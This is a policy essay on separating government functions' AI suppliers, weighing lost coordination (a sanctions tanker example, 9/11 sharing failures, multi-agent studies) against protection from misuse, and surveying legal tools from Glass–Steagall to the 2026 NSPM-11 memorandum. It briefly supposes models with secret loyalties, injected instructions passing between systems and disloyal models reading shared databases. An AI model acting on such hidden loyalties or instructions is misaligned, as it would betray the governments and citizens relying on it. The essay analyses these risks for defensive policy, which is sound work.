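General models cost more to run than small ones because each answer requires more computing. For simple tasks, an institution can fine-tune a model and then compress it until it is just good enough, but the saving can be small. In late 2024, OpenAI charged about $1 for every 100,000 tokens that GPT-4o wrote. At that price, a benefits office would pay about $200,000 for ten million letters of 2,000 tokens each. A model at a tenth of the price would save $180,000, which is little for an office that sends ten million letters. An agent that works through a file for an hour may use hundreds of times as many tokens as a letter, and that cost gives a ministry a good reason to use smaller models for routine steps.

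A ministry that switches to a smaller model may still have the same supplier, because companies often sell small and large versions of the same model family. The switch helps separation most when the small model is an open-weight one from a different company.

Institutions also save less from sharing a system when they cannot pool their data. An army will not send its war plans to a system that serves the housing office, and Germany's constitutional court restricts how authorities may reuse information citizens give them. Each ministry therefore has to do its own fine-tuning, even if all of them use the same model, and loses little by fine-tuning a different one. These limits lead to different adapted versions but hardly affect the shared base model, which learns mostly from public text before any ministry adds its files.

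Korinek and Vipra point out that privacy rules such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation can favour large companies. When these rules restrict the transfer of data between firms, those that already hold the most data gain an advantage, and other firms have a reason to merge with them. Korinek and Vipra suggest that regulators could require developers and cloud companies to keep certain data in silos, so that one division may not use it to train another's models. The EU already imposes a similar duty on the largest platforms under its Digital Markets Act. Such silos would also prevent a developer from using what it learned from one ministry's contract in its work for another.

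Buyers who fear being locked in to one supplier have a reason to hold contracts with several. This fear led the Pentagon to sign up several developers after its dispute with Anthropic, and led the British government to buy models in a way that lets officials switch between them. Common standards for connecting software to models, which Korinek and Vipra recommend, would make switching easier. But easy switching also lets every ministry move to the best model, so they can all end up using the same one sooner.

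## What does separation cost in coordination?

Separation slows down work that crosses functions and adds points where information can get lost. Whenever the treasury needs something from the army, people have to request it, decide whether to release it and put it in a form the other system can use. Most of this extra work comes from barriers around each ministry's data, and much less from using different developers. Buying three models from three developers may cost little more than buying one.

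### Stopping one tanker

Enforcing financial sanctions can involve all three functions. Suppose a government bans payments for oil from a certain country, and its defence system detects a tanker loading there in satellite images. To stop the sale, officials have to find the payment in banking data and check the cargo papers held by customs, which is part of the administration. They may also need a warship to inspect the tanker.

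One shared system could compare all these records within minutes, and officials could then decide whether to freeze the money and board the ship. If each function has its own system and barriers, the case changes hands four times.

| Hand-off | Cause of delay | Possible error | Mistake the receiving system could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence gives the treasury the tanker's name | An officer removes secret details | The officer also removes the registration number, and two ships share the name | The owner's accounts show a sale of grain, not oil |
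| The treasury asks customs for the cargo papers | A lawyer checks that customs may release them | The treasury spells the owner's name differently | Port records place the ship elsewhere that day |
| Customs sends the papers | An official converts them to the treasury's format | The copy omits a later correction | The cargo's value does not match the payment |
| The treasury asks the navy to board | A commander reads the case and asks questions | The summary doesn't mention that one match was uncertain | Newer images show a different ship |

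The numbers here are invented for illustration. If each of the four hand-offs takes six hours, the navy gets the case a day after the sighting. By then a tanker moving at 12 knots has travelled 288 nautical miles, and the payment may have cleared. If each hand-off also has a 2% chance of losing a detail that the case needs, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%.

Separate systems would be better at clearing innocent ships. Suppose the defence system names the wrong ship in 5 cases out of 100. Comparing the records exposes half of these mistakes, whichever system does it, and leaves 2.5. If the treasury and customs use another developer's model, it might catch 40% of the remaining mistakes, judging by how much leading models' errors overlap, and leave 1.5. In 100 cases, separation would spare one innocent ship and let about seven guilty ones escape. A tanker that escapes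 can sell its oil, while boarding the wrong ship could start a dispute with another country.

Nearly all the delay in this example comes from the barriers. Models from three different developers would finish in minutes if they could search one another's records, while three copies of one model would still need a day if strict barriers separated them. But the same barriers would slow a president who wanted to freeze an opposition party's accounts, because any official reviewing the hand-offs could refuse.

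### What agencies kept from one another before 9/11

Barriers between agencies can do great harm. *How to Do It?*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, describes several ways that information failed to reach the people who needed it. In January 2000 the National Security Agency had information that would have helped identify Nawaf al Hazmi, later one of the hijackers, but it had not distributed the information and nobody asked for it. In other cases, agencies shared information only through a restricted channel, or could not share it when asked.

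The commission criticised the rule that officials must show a "need to know" before they receive information, because the rule assumes someone can tell in advance who will need that information. Officials also risked punishment for sharing too much but not for sharing too little. A customs official deciding whether to release a tanker's papers could face the same incentives.

But the commission thought poor sharing was a symptom of a deeper problem. Nobody was firmly in charge of a case, with the power to draw information from any agency, assign the work and track its progress. A shared AI model would not have put anyone in charge. After the attacks, officials tried to share more and passed on practically every threat report, however dubious, which made coordination harder. Connected AI systems could flood one another with alerts much faster.

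Congress responded in 2004 by creating a director of national intelligence and a National Counterterrorism Center, and by ordering agencies to share terrorism information, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The March 2025 order on information silos extends the same idea to ordinary administration. The evidence is somewhat one-sided, though, because investigators of an attack find the secrets that agencies should have shared but not the leaks that limits on sharing prevented.

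### Connecting one country's armed forces

Connecting systems is difficult even within one function. Since 2019 the US military has been trying to link its command systems across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace, an effort now called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. It is meant to replace "swivel chair" analysis, in which an analyst reads several systems and enters their data by hand.

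*Battle Management* (2023), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), described the military's effort to share command data as still in its early stages. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) reported that the armed services were still working largely in isolation, without clear goals. Overly strict secrecy rules made the data hard to share, and the officials interviewed knew of nobody working on a solution. The effort's leaders said such problems were beyond their remit. In July 2026 all three of GAO's recommendations, including a common framework to guide investment, were still open.

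These services share a department and a secretary. A navy, a treasury and a customs service that answer to different ministers and follow different laws would probably find it harder to connect their systems. But GAO recommended a common framework, which several suppliers could follow, so its findings do not support buying everything from one company.

Another problem is that different models may judge the same evidence differently. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, reports that NATO officials have acknowledged that member states' AI systems use different confidence thresholds, the scores at which users may act on a system's finding. Kreps imagines two allied teams with the same surveillance feed. One fires as soon as its system recommends it, while the other waits for a person to check. The strike is delayed, both teams watch the same area, and aircraft waste fuel. This hypothetical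 case doesn't show how often such delays happen.

In the tanker case, the defence system might assign 90% confidence to a match when the treasury's rules require 95%. The case would then stop even though both systems were working properly. Roslyn Layton, a technology consultant who supports the Pentagon's use of several AI suppliers, accepts in a commentary for Federal News Network that this makes integration harder and coordination more complex. She thinks avoiding dependence on one company justifies the added difficulty, but doesn't estimate how great it is. Rulers who divide their armies to prevent coups can face a much greater loss, because their forces may fight less effectively.

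### Teams of AI agents

If ministries use AI agents, those agents will have to work together too. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) from Google Research, Google DeepMind and MIT tested when several agents do better than one. They ran 260 combinations of task, model and team design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

The experiment compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In the first, agents worked alone and their answers were joined. In the second, a lead agent assigned and checked the work, and in the third, agents debated one another. The fourth combined a lead agent with direct messages between agents. Each arrangement had the same tools and a matched computing budget. The table gives average success rates.

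| Task | One agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% |
| Computer administration | 34.4% | 35.0% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% |

Across all tasks and team designs, teams did about as well as single agents, with an average difference of −0.3%. Teams helped in financial analysis because agents could study regulatory news, company filings and business operations at the same time while a lead agent combined the results. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before. A single agent looked up the recipe for a wall, moved the stone and built it in three turns. A team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see, and spent much of its budget on messages. Agents that worked alone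 and pooled their answers did worst, at 17%.

In sanctions enforcement, separate systems could search images, payments and cargo papers at the same time, but freezing the money and boarding the ship have to happen in the right order. A government might therefore let its systems search in parallel and put one official in charge of sequencing the freeze and the boarding.

The study also reported that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams that did no checking, compared with 4.4-fold in teams with a lead agent. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, while the teams' failure rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of single agents. Teams with a lead agent still needed nearly four times as many turns as one agent.

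Kim and colleagues suggested that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. If so, the overhead of coordination will grow relative to its benefits as models improve. The threshold is uncertain because the statistical term behind it was no longer significant under a stricter test.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested this rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, which resembles work in a benefits office. In their teams, a lead agent talked to the customer, a second agent controlled the database and a third advised on policy. The teams did worse than a single agent in 12 of 13 valid comparisons and tied in the other. In the main analysis, they scored 28 percentage points lower on average. Without a budget limit, they at best matched a single agent, using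 5.5 times as many tokens as a typical one.

About three quarters of the lead agent's orders to change the database were not carried out exactly as written. The lead agent could not see the formats the database tools required, a design fault that Yang and Shi disclosed but did not fix in the full test. The result therefore partly reflects a bad interface, though a ministry's system could have the same fault. The policy adviser did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, but it ran on the same model as the other agents. An adviser running on a different developer's model might have caught more.

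Separate ministries have one advantage over these teams because they know different things. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proves that messages between agents cannot add information if every agent starts with the same evidence. Messages can help when the evidence is divided, but only if agents disclose the right parts and combine them correctly. In a test with an open-weight model, agents that each held part of the evidence scored below random guessing among four answers, even after debating. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) argues that agents also lose some of their reasoning when they compress it into short messages, and that the losses compound with each layer.

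*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents did better than teams of agents on questions that require several steps of reasoning when both had the same computing budget. Teams became competitive when the single agent could no longer use all its information well. A shared government system could have this problem if it had to read every ministry's files at once.

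These studies offer little evidence about using different developers. Kim and colleagues tried 13 teams of mixed models on web research, but only one combined models from different companies, with a Google model leading OpenAI agents. It scored 20 points below a team using only the stronger model. A team that mixed two Google models did almost as badly, at 19 points below, so combining companies may not have caused the drop. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) considers using several agents most defensible where permissions, models or institutional owners differ, as they do between an army and a tax office.

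### Ways to reduce the cost

Common data formats would prevent many errors. If they cut the chance of losing a detail from 2% to 0.5% per hand-off, about two guilty tankers in 100 would escape because of lost details, instead of seven. Kreps proposes that every AI recommendation include the time, the model version, the threshold and the supporting evidence, so that investigators could reconstruct a decision. She also proposes standard thresholds across allies, under which high confidence could allow immediate action, medium would require human review and low would mean collecting more information.

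But a forger who learned the common format could write one false record that all three systems accept, and the format would make the databases easier to merge. Common thresholds would also make the systems less varied. If every system acted at 90%, a fake signal that scored 91% would get through all of them, while a system with a stricter threshold might have stopped it.

Narrow interfaces protect more than free text does. The treasury's system could ask customs whether a certain ship had declared oil that week and receive only "yes", "no" or "unknown". Such an answer could not carry a hidden instruction from one system to another, as free text could. The question would still reveal which ship the government suspected, and the treasury could reconstruct much of the customs database by asking thousands of such questions. Customs could limit the number of questions and log who asked them. Narrow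 interfaces also share the weakness of "need to know", because officials can only ask questions that the designers foresaw.

Coordination costs also depend on the number of links between systems. If every system has a direct link to every other, three systems need three links and six need fifteen. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that token costs grew with the square of the number of agents, and that performance rose and then fell as agents were added.

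The 9/11 Commission wanted agencies to be able to search one another's databases under looser limits. Each report would begin with the most shareable version of the facts, separate from the secret sources behind them. Anyone who needed more could ask, and the network would apply its access rules and record the request. This system would help an analyst notice unexpected connections but would also give an intruder or a disloyal model far more to read.

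Human liaison officers can notice connections without linking the systems. A customs officer stationed at naval headquarters could see the tanker report and know which records to check. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center already recruited such officers from other agencies, and a 1986 law required American officers to serve outside their own service to be promoted. But the 9/11 Commission warned that there were too few experienced experts to staff all the centres that wanted them. Liaison officers who see several ministries' secrets are also valuable targets for spies.

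The commission's counterterrorism centre was a larger version of this idea. It would combine intelligence and plan operations, but the agencies would carry them out and could object. A sanctions centre could work the same way, assembling the case while the treasury still controlled the freeze and the navy controlled the boarding. The commission admitted that its centre might concentrate too much power, and wanted a law or executive order to limit its authority. The president would settle unresolved disputes, so the arrangement would offer little protection against a president who was part of the plot.

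Emergency powers to connect the systems temporarily would recover the most speed but give up the most protection. A law could require approval from both the government and a court or legislative committee, and close the link after 72 hours unless both renewed it. But a leader planning a coup has a strong reason to declare an emergency. Closing the link also doesn't erase what people or models copied while it was open. Officials would need to rehearse connecting the systems for this to work in a crisis, and each rehearsal would open the link again.

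Temporary arrangements can also become permanent. The 9/11 Commission argued that a government can reorganise during a war, noting that the United States created the Joint Chiefs of Staff and built the Pentagon during World War II. Both outlasted the war by decades.

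## Could a separation rule be enforced, and would it last?

A government could impose a separation rule on its own agencies within months through its AI purchasing terms, but the same government, or the next one, could drop the rule just as quickly. A law would be harder to remove and could also cover private banks. However, exemptions and mergers can weaken a legal separation long before it is repealed, as happened in banking.

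### The available instruments

| Instrument | Precedent | What it could reach | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing rules | US agencies bar a contractor that wrote a system's specification from bidding to supply it | Government agencies and their contractors | A new administration can rewrite them |
| Statute | The Glass–Steagall Act of 1933 separated two kinds of banking | Agencies and private banks | Regulators interpret the definitions and grant exemptions |
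| Competition law | The 1984 break-up of the telephone company AT&T, which kept its former local companies out of long-distance calls until 1996 | Mergers and abuses by dominant companies | Serving three functions is not in itself an offence |
| Licensing | A 1975 US rule against owning a newspaper and a broadcaster in the same market, which regulators dropped in 2017 | Developers, whoever their customers are | Needs a licensing body, which may issue waivers |
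| Contract terms | OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon | The companies and agencies that sign | The parties can renegotiate |

Competition law would mainly help by preventing mergers. It could not stop an army, a bank and a tax office from each choosing the best product, even if the same company supplied all three.

Licensing could reach further, but the United States does not license AI developers. Stanger recounts that in July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed something close to a licence. A standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator of American stockbrokers, would test models for dangerous abilities, and models would eventually have to pass before release in the United States. These tests concern what a model can do, so a separation rule would need an extra condition on whom the developer may serve.

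### How Glass–Steagall wore away

In the 1920s large American banks took deposits and also sold shares and bonds through affiliated firms. After thousands of banks failed in the Depression, Congress passed the Banking Act of 1933, whose separation provisions became known as the Glass–Steagall Act. Banks could no longer underwrite most securities (buy new issues from companies to resell to investors), though they could still deal in government bonds. Securities firms could no longer take deposits. The act also barred banks from affiliating with companies "engaged principally" in the securities business, and from sharing directors or officers with firms that mainly did such business. J.P. Morgan chose to remain a deposit-taking bank, and several of its partners left to found Morgan Stanley in 1935.

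The weak point was the word "principally". In 1987 the Federal Reserve allowed some banking groups to own subsidiaries that underwrote forbidden securities, if this brought in no more than 5% of the subsidiary's revenue. It raised the limit to 10% in 1989 and 25% in 1996. Revenue from government bonds counted towards total revenue, so under the 10% limit a subsidiary earning $900 million from permitted business could earn $100 million from forbidden business, and it could raise that allowance by trading more government bonds.

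In 1998 the bank Citicorp merged with Travelers, an insurance group that owned the investment bank Salomon Smith Barney. The law gave a new banking group at least two years to sell businesses it was not allowed to own, so the companies could merge first and then lobby to change the law. In November 1999 Congress repealed the bans on affiliation and shared directors. The other two provisions survive, so a bank still may not underwrite most securities itself, but one company may now own both a bank and a securities firm.

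Critics blame the repeal for some of the risks that led to the 2008 financial crisis. Defenders reply that Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two of the firms at its centre, were investment banks that the old act would have left alone.

An AI rule would need a better measure than "principally". Suppose a developer that supplied the army could receive no more than 5% of the tax office's spending on AI. OpenAI's $1 offer to US agencies would have fallen within that limit however much the tax office used ChatGPT. Counting decisions or hours of use would be more accurate, but officials would have to collect those figures from every contractor.

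### Britain's ring-fence

After the 2008 crisis, Britain chose a milder separation. Under a 2013 law that took full effect in January 2019, a banking group with more than £25 billion of deposits from individuals and small businesses had to put them in a separate company. This ring-fenced bank has its own board and capital and deals with the rest of its group as it would with an outsider. It cannot do most investment banking, but its parent can also own an investment bank, as Barclays and HSBC do.

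In early 2023, when the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank was about to fail, HSBC bought it for £1, and ministers exempted it from some of the ring-fencing rules so that HSBC could fund it. In February 2025 the Treasury raised the ring-fencing threshold to £35 billion, exempted groups that do little investment banking and let ring-fenced banks offer more services. That spring the heads of HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander UK asked the government to abolish the ring-fence, while the head of Barclays defended it. In July 2025 the government announced another review.

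Ministers made these changes by order, without a new act of Parliament. Putting the threshold in the act itself would have made it harder both to loosen and to correct. Some loosening may be sensible. An official panel concluded in 2022 that the ring-fence would become less valuable as Britain got better at winding up failing banks safely. A separation rule for AI might likewise become less necessary if researchers found a reliable way to detect secret loyalties.

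A ring-fence for AI, like the one used in banking, would let one developer serve both the army and the tax office through separate subsidiaries. Unlike money, however, model weights can be in both subsidiaries at once, because the developer can copy them at almost no cost. To keep the systems separate, the rule would have to require each subsidiary to train its own base model, which would remove most of the saving that makes a ring-fence attractive.

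### Separating technology companies

Legal scholars have proposed similar measures for technology companies. Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, argued in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019) that a dominant platform should not compete with the businesses that depend on it. Amazon, for example, runs a marketplace and sells its own goods there, so it has a reason to favour them. Khan preferred a clear ban to a rule against unfair treatment, partly because a ban would be easier for regulators to apply. She drew on earlier American separations, including those for railways, banks and television networks.

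The railway rule had the same weakness as Glass–Steagall. In 1906 Congress barred railways from carrying most goods in which they had an interest, to stop them from undercutting independent coal producers. Three years later the Supreme Court held that owning shares in a coal company did not give a railway an interest in its coal. A rule that barred a developer from serving two functions could fail in the same way if the developer owned part of a company that served the second function.

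In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman apply this tradition to the layers of AI, from chips and cloud computing to models and the products built on them. Their tools include separating layers, requiring companies to treat customers equally, and providing AI publicly. Banning cloud companies from owning models would remove one reason for them to promote a single model to every ministry. Separating layers would also help keep several developers in business, but all three ministries could still choose the same independent developer.

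### Which model is inside the product?

Enforcers cannot apply a rule about developers unless they know which base model each product uses. Contractors may not want to disclose this, and their contracts may not require it. Tillipman (2026) explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that when a model reaches the military through an integrator, a separate agreement between the integrator and the developer may govern its use, and the government may not be a party to it.

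Congress has already barred agencies from using certain suppliers. The annual defence act for fiscal year 2019 effectively banned the government from using equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and the 2026 act bans certain foreign AI products such as DeepSeek's (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). But a model is harder to trace than a router, because anyone can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it and sell it under another name.

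An inspector who has both models' weights can compare them directly, because fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly. With access only to the finished product, the inspector could ask it thousands of difficult questions and see whether it makes the same mistakes as a known model. Near-perfect agreement, like the 99.9% that Kim and colleagues found between a Google model and one from Writer, would be strong evidence of a link. Moderate agreement would be weak evidence, because the best models share many errors. An inspection could also miss a model if the integrator sends different requests to different models or switches models afterwards.

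Enforcement would therefore have to rely mainly on disclosure. A rule could require contractors to declare every base model and version they use and to report changes before making them, with fines for false declarations. Inspectors would then need to test only a sample. The United States is preparing part of such a system. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. But only systems with at least 500 users a year count as major, and they point out that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few. An inventory with that threshold could omit a targeting system that twenty officers use.

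Secrecy makes the military part harder to check. Rozenshtein uses law professor Ashley Deeks's term "double black box" for AI that nobody fully understands in classified operations. Congress would depend on the executive to tell it which models the military uses, so the rule would need inspectors with security clearance who report to Congress. Staffing also limits enforcement. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a commentary on the Pentagon's AI strategy, warns that retirements and job cuts are shrinking the workforce that oversees purchases while officials gain more power to waive rules.

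### When suppliers merge

A merger can defeat the purpose of a rule about suppliers without breaking it, as happened with rocket launches. In 2003 Congress made it national policy to keep at least two families of rockets available for military and intelligence satellites. Boeing's Delta IV and Lockheed Martin's Atlas V met that aim. In 2006 the two companies combined their launch businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance. The government still had two families of rockets but bought them from one supplier, and it had no certified alternative until SpaceX qualified in 2015.

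SpaceX then joined the AI market by buying xAI in February 2026. The purchase linked the government's supply of AI to its supply of satellite launches, though it did not reduce the number of base models. If the government disagreed with SpaceX over the terms for Grok, it would be in a dispute with a company that also launches its satellites. A rule that covered only AI contracts would not account for this link.

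Companies can also combine without a formal merger. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI developer, and paid to license its models. Britain's competition authority decided that this counted as a merger but allowed it. A separation rule would have to cover licences and transfers of staff, because a developer that loses its researchers may soon offer its customers another company's model.

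The rule would also have to state what happens if, for example, the army's developer buys the treasury's. Requiring an immediate change would leave the army or the treasury without its model. About eight months after Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to stop using Claude, Toh and Mullins still found it unclear whether the department had an adequate replacement. Allowing two years would give the merged company time to lobby, as Citicorp and Travelers did. It might be better to require the company to keep the two models and their teams apart until one customer had moved to another developer, with a deadline that only the legislature could extend.

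### The power to exclude a supplier

A separation rule needs some power to exclude suppliers, since a developer that ignored it would otherwise lose nothing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, includes such a power. Trump criticised "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so they could quickly adopt models from several vendors. He also ordered agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. The order covers subcontractors, so an agency could use it against a developer whose model is built into another company's product.

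But this power can also reduce diversity. One of those policies prohibits any company from having the ability to block, disable or degrade an AI system on which personnel depend. That is a reasonable protection in a war, but it also means that developers who keep a technical veto over how the government uses their models could lose their contracts. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year, and the memorandum requires them to inform two of the president's advisers, but not Congress.

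Suppose five developers can supply a government and two refuse its terms. The remaining three are just enough to give each function its own developer, so a merger between any two of them would break the separation.

The memorandum does not promote separation by function. It directs agencies to share AI across national security missions where possible and to set up exchanges of data and models between secure networks. It also creates no right enforceable in court, so an excluded developer could not use it to force agencies to keep several suppliers.

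The D.C. Circuit widened the power to exclude companies when it held that a company can be a supply chain risk without hostile intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes Judge Karen Henderson's dissent, which warned that a contractor would now count as a risk if it was willing and able to enforce a limit that the department considered unreasonable. CCIA is a trade association of technology companies that would benefit from a narrower reading. But its concern also applies to separation, because a government could exclude a developer for enforcing its terms and call the decision a security measure.

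A legislature could make the power to exclude a company safer by listing the permitted grounds, such as a security flaw, a false declaration or serving a second function. It could also require written reasons, give the company a hearing and forbid any exclusion that would leave fewer than a set number of developers, except in an emergency. That minimum would sometimes protect a bad supplier, and the government would need the emergency exception to remove a compromised one.

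### Contracts or legislation?

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon started a wider argument about who should limit the government's use of AI. In the Lawfare article that Toh and Mullins cite, Tillipman calls the current American approach "regulation by contract" and argues that it cannot govern surveillance, autonomous weapons or intelligence work. Unlike a statute, a contract binds only those who sign it.

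OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon is her main example. According to the terms OpenAI disclosed, the military may use the company's AI for any lawful purpose, and the company added that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance". Tillipman thinks the word "intentionally" could allow surveillance that results from a broader task. The government decides whether its own use is lawful, and the company can usually object only afterwards, in a process that may take months or years and in which the usual remedy is money. OpenAI says it can enforce its limits through technical controls it operates itself. Tillipman considers these potentially more effective than the written terms but asks whether the controls or the terms would prevail if the controls blocked a lawful use.

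The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that governments can use contracts to turn legal and policy aims into technical requirements, which shape a system before anyone deploys it. Contracts can also spread a rule quickly, since the Pentagon's requirements can become de facto standards outside the military, according to Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026). Requirements that work against diversity can spread the same way. Tillipman reports that GSA drafted a clause to stop AI systems sold to civilian agencies from refusing work because of the supplier's own policies, which would extend the Pentagon's approach to the administrative function.

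In ITIF's *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (2026), Daniel Castro argues that Congress should set the limits on military AI instead of leaving them to executive pressure or a company's terms. Toh and Mullins add that the military has little ability to oversee models it rents, so a law would also need officials with enough expertise to check compliance. But legislatures are slow. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (April 2026) reported that Congress was far from passing such limits, while Google had agreed to terms more permissive than OpenAI's.

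The case for legislation is stronger for separation than for limits on use. A contract between the army and one developer can restrict what the army does with a model, but it cannot control what the treasury buys. Only someone with authority over both can assign them different developers. A president could do so by order, but that president or a later one could reverse it. Contracts would still be useful for details, such as requiring suppliers to disclose their base models.

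### What Congress has considered

The U.S. Senate's *Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act of 2025* (2025), sponsored by Democrat Elizabeth Warren and Republican Eric Schmitt, is the bill that comes closest to requiring several AI suppliers. It covers cloud, data and AI companies that have had at least $50 million in Pentagon contracts in any of the previous five fiscal years, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for certain requirements relating to cloud, data infrastructure*. The Pentagon would have to award their contracts competitively and give priority to technology that works across several clouds, unless this was infeasible or a risk to national security. One company could still win every contract, so the bill would not guarantee several suppliers.

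Congress has adopted only a small part of the bill. Its provisions in the defence act for fiscal year 2026 require the Pentagon to report on competition among AI and cloud suppliers, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025). In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put more of the bill into its draft for 2027. The *Executive Summary of the FY 27 NDAA* from Warren's office lists a competitive process for buying AI, priority for multi-vendor technology and a ban on contractors using the Pentagon's information to train commercial products. Even these provisions would not set a minimum number of developers or apply to the treasury, the tax office or banks.

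The draft then stalled. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that a Senate vote to begin debate failed on 14 July and that the House passed its own version on 22 July, by 219 votes to 206. Negotiators had not agreed on a final text by the second half of November, and Democrats have promised close scrutiny of the Pentagon's contracts once they control Congress, according to The Legal 500.
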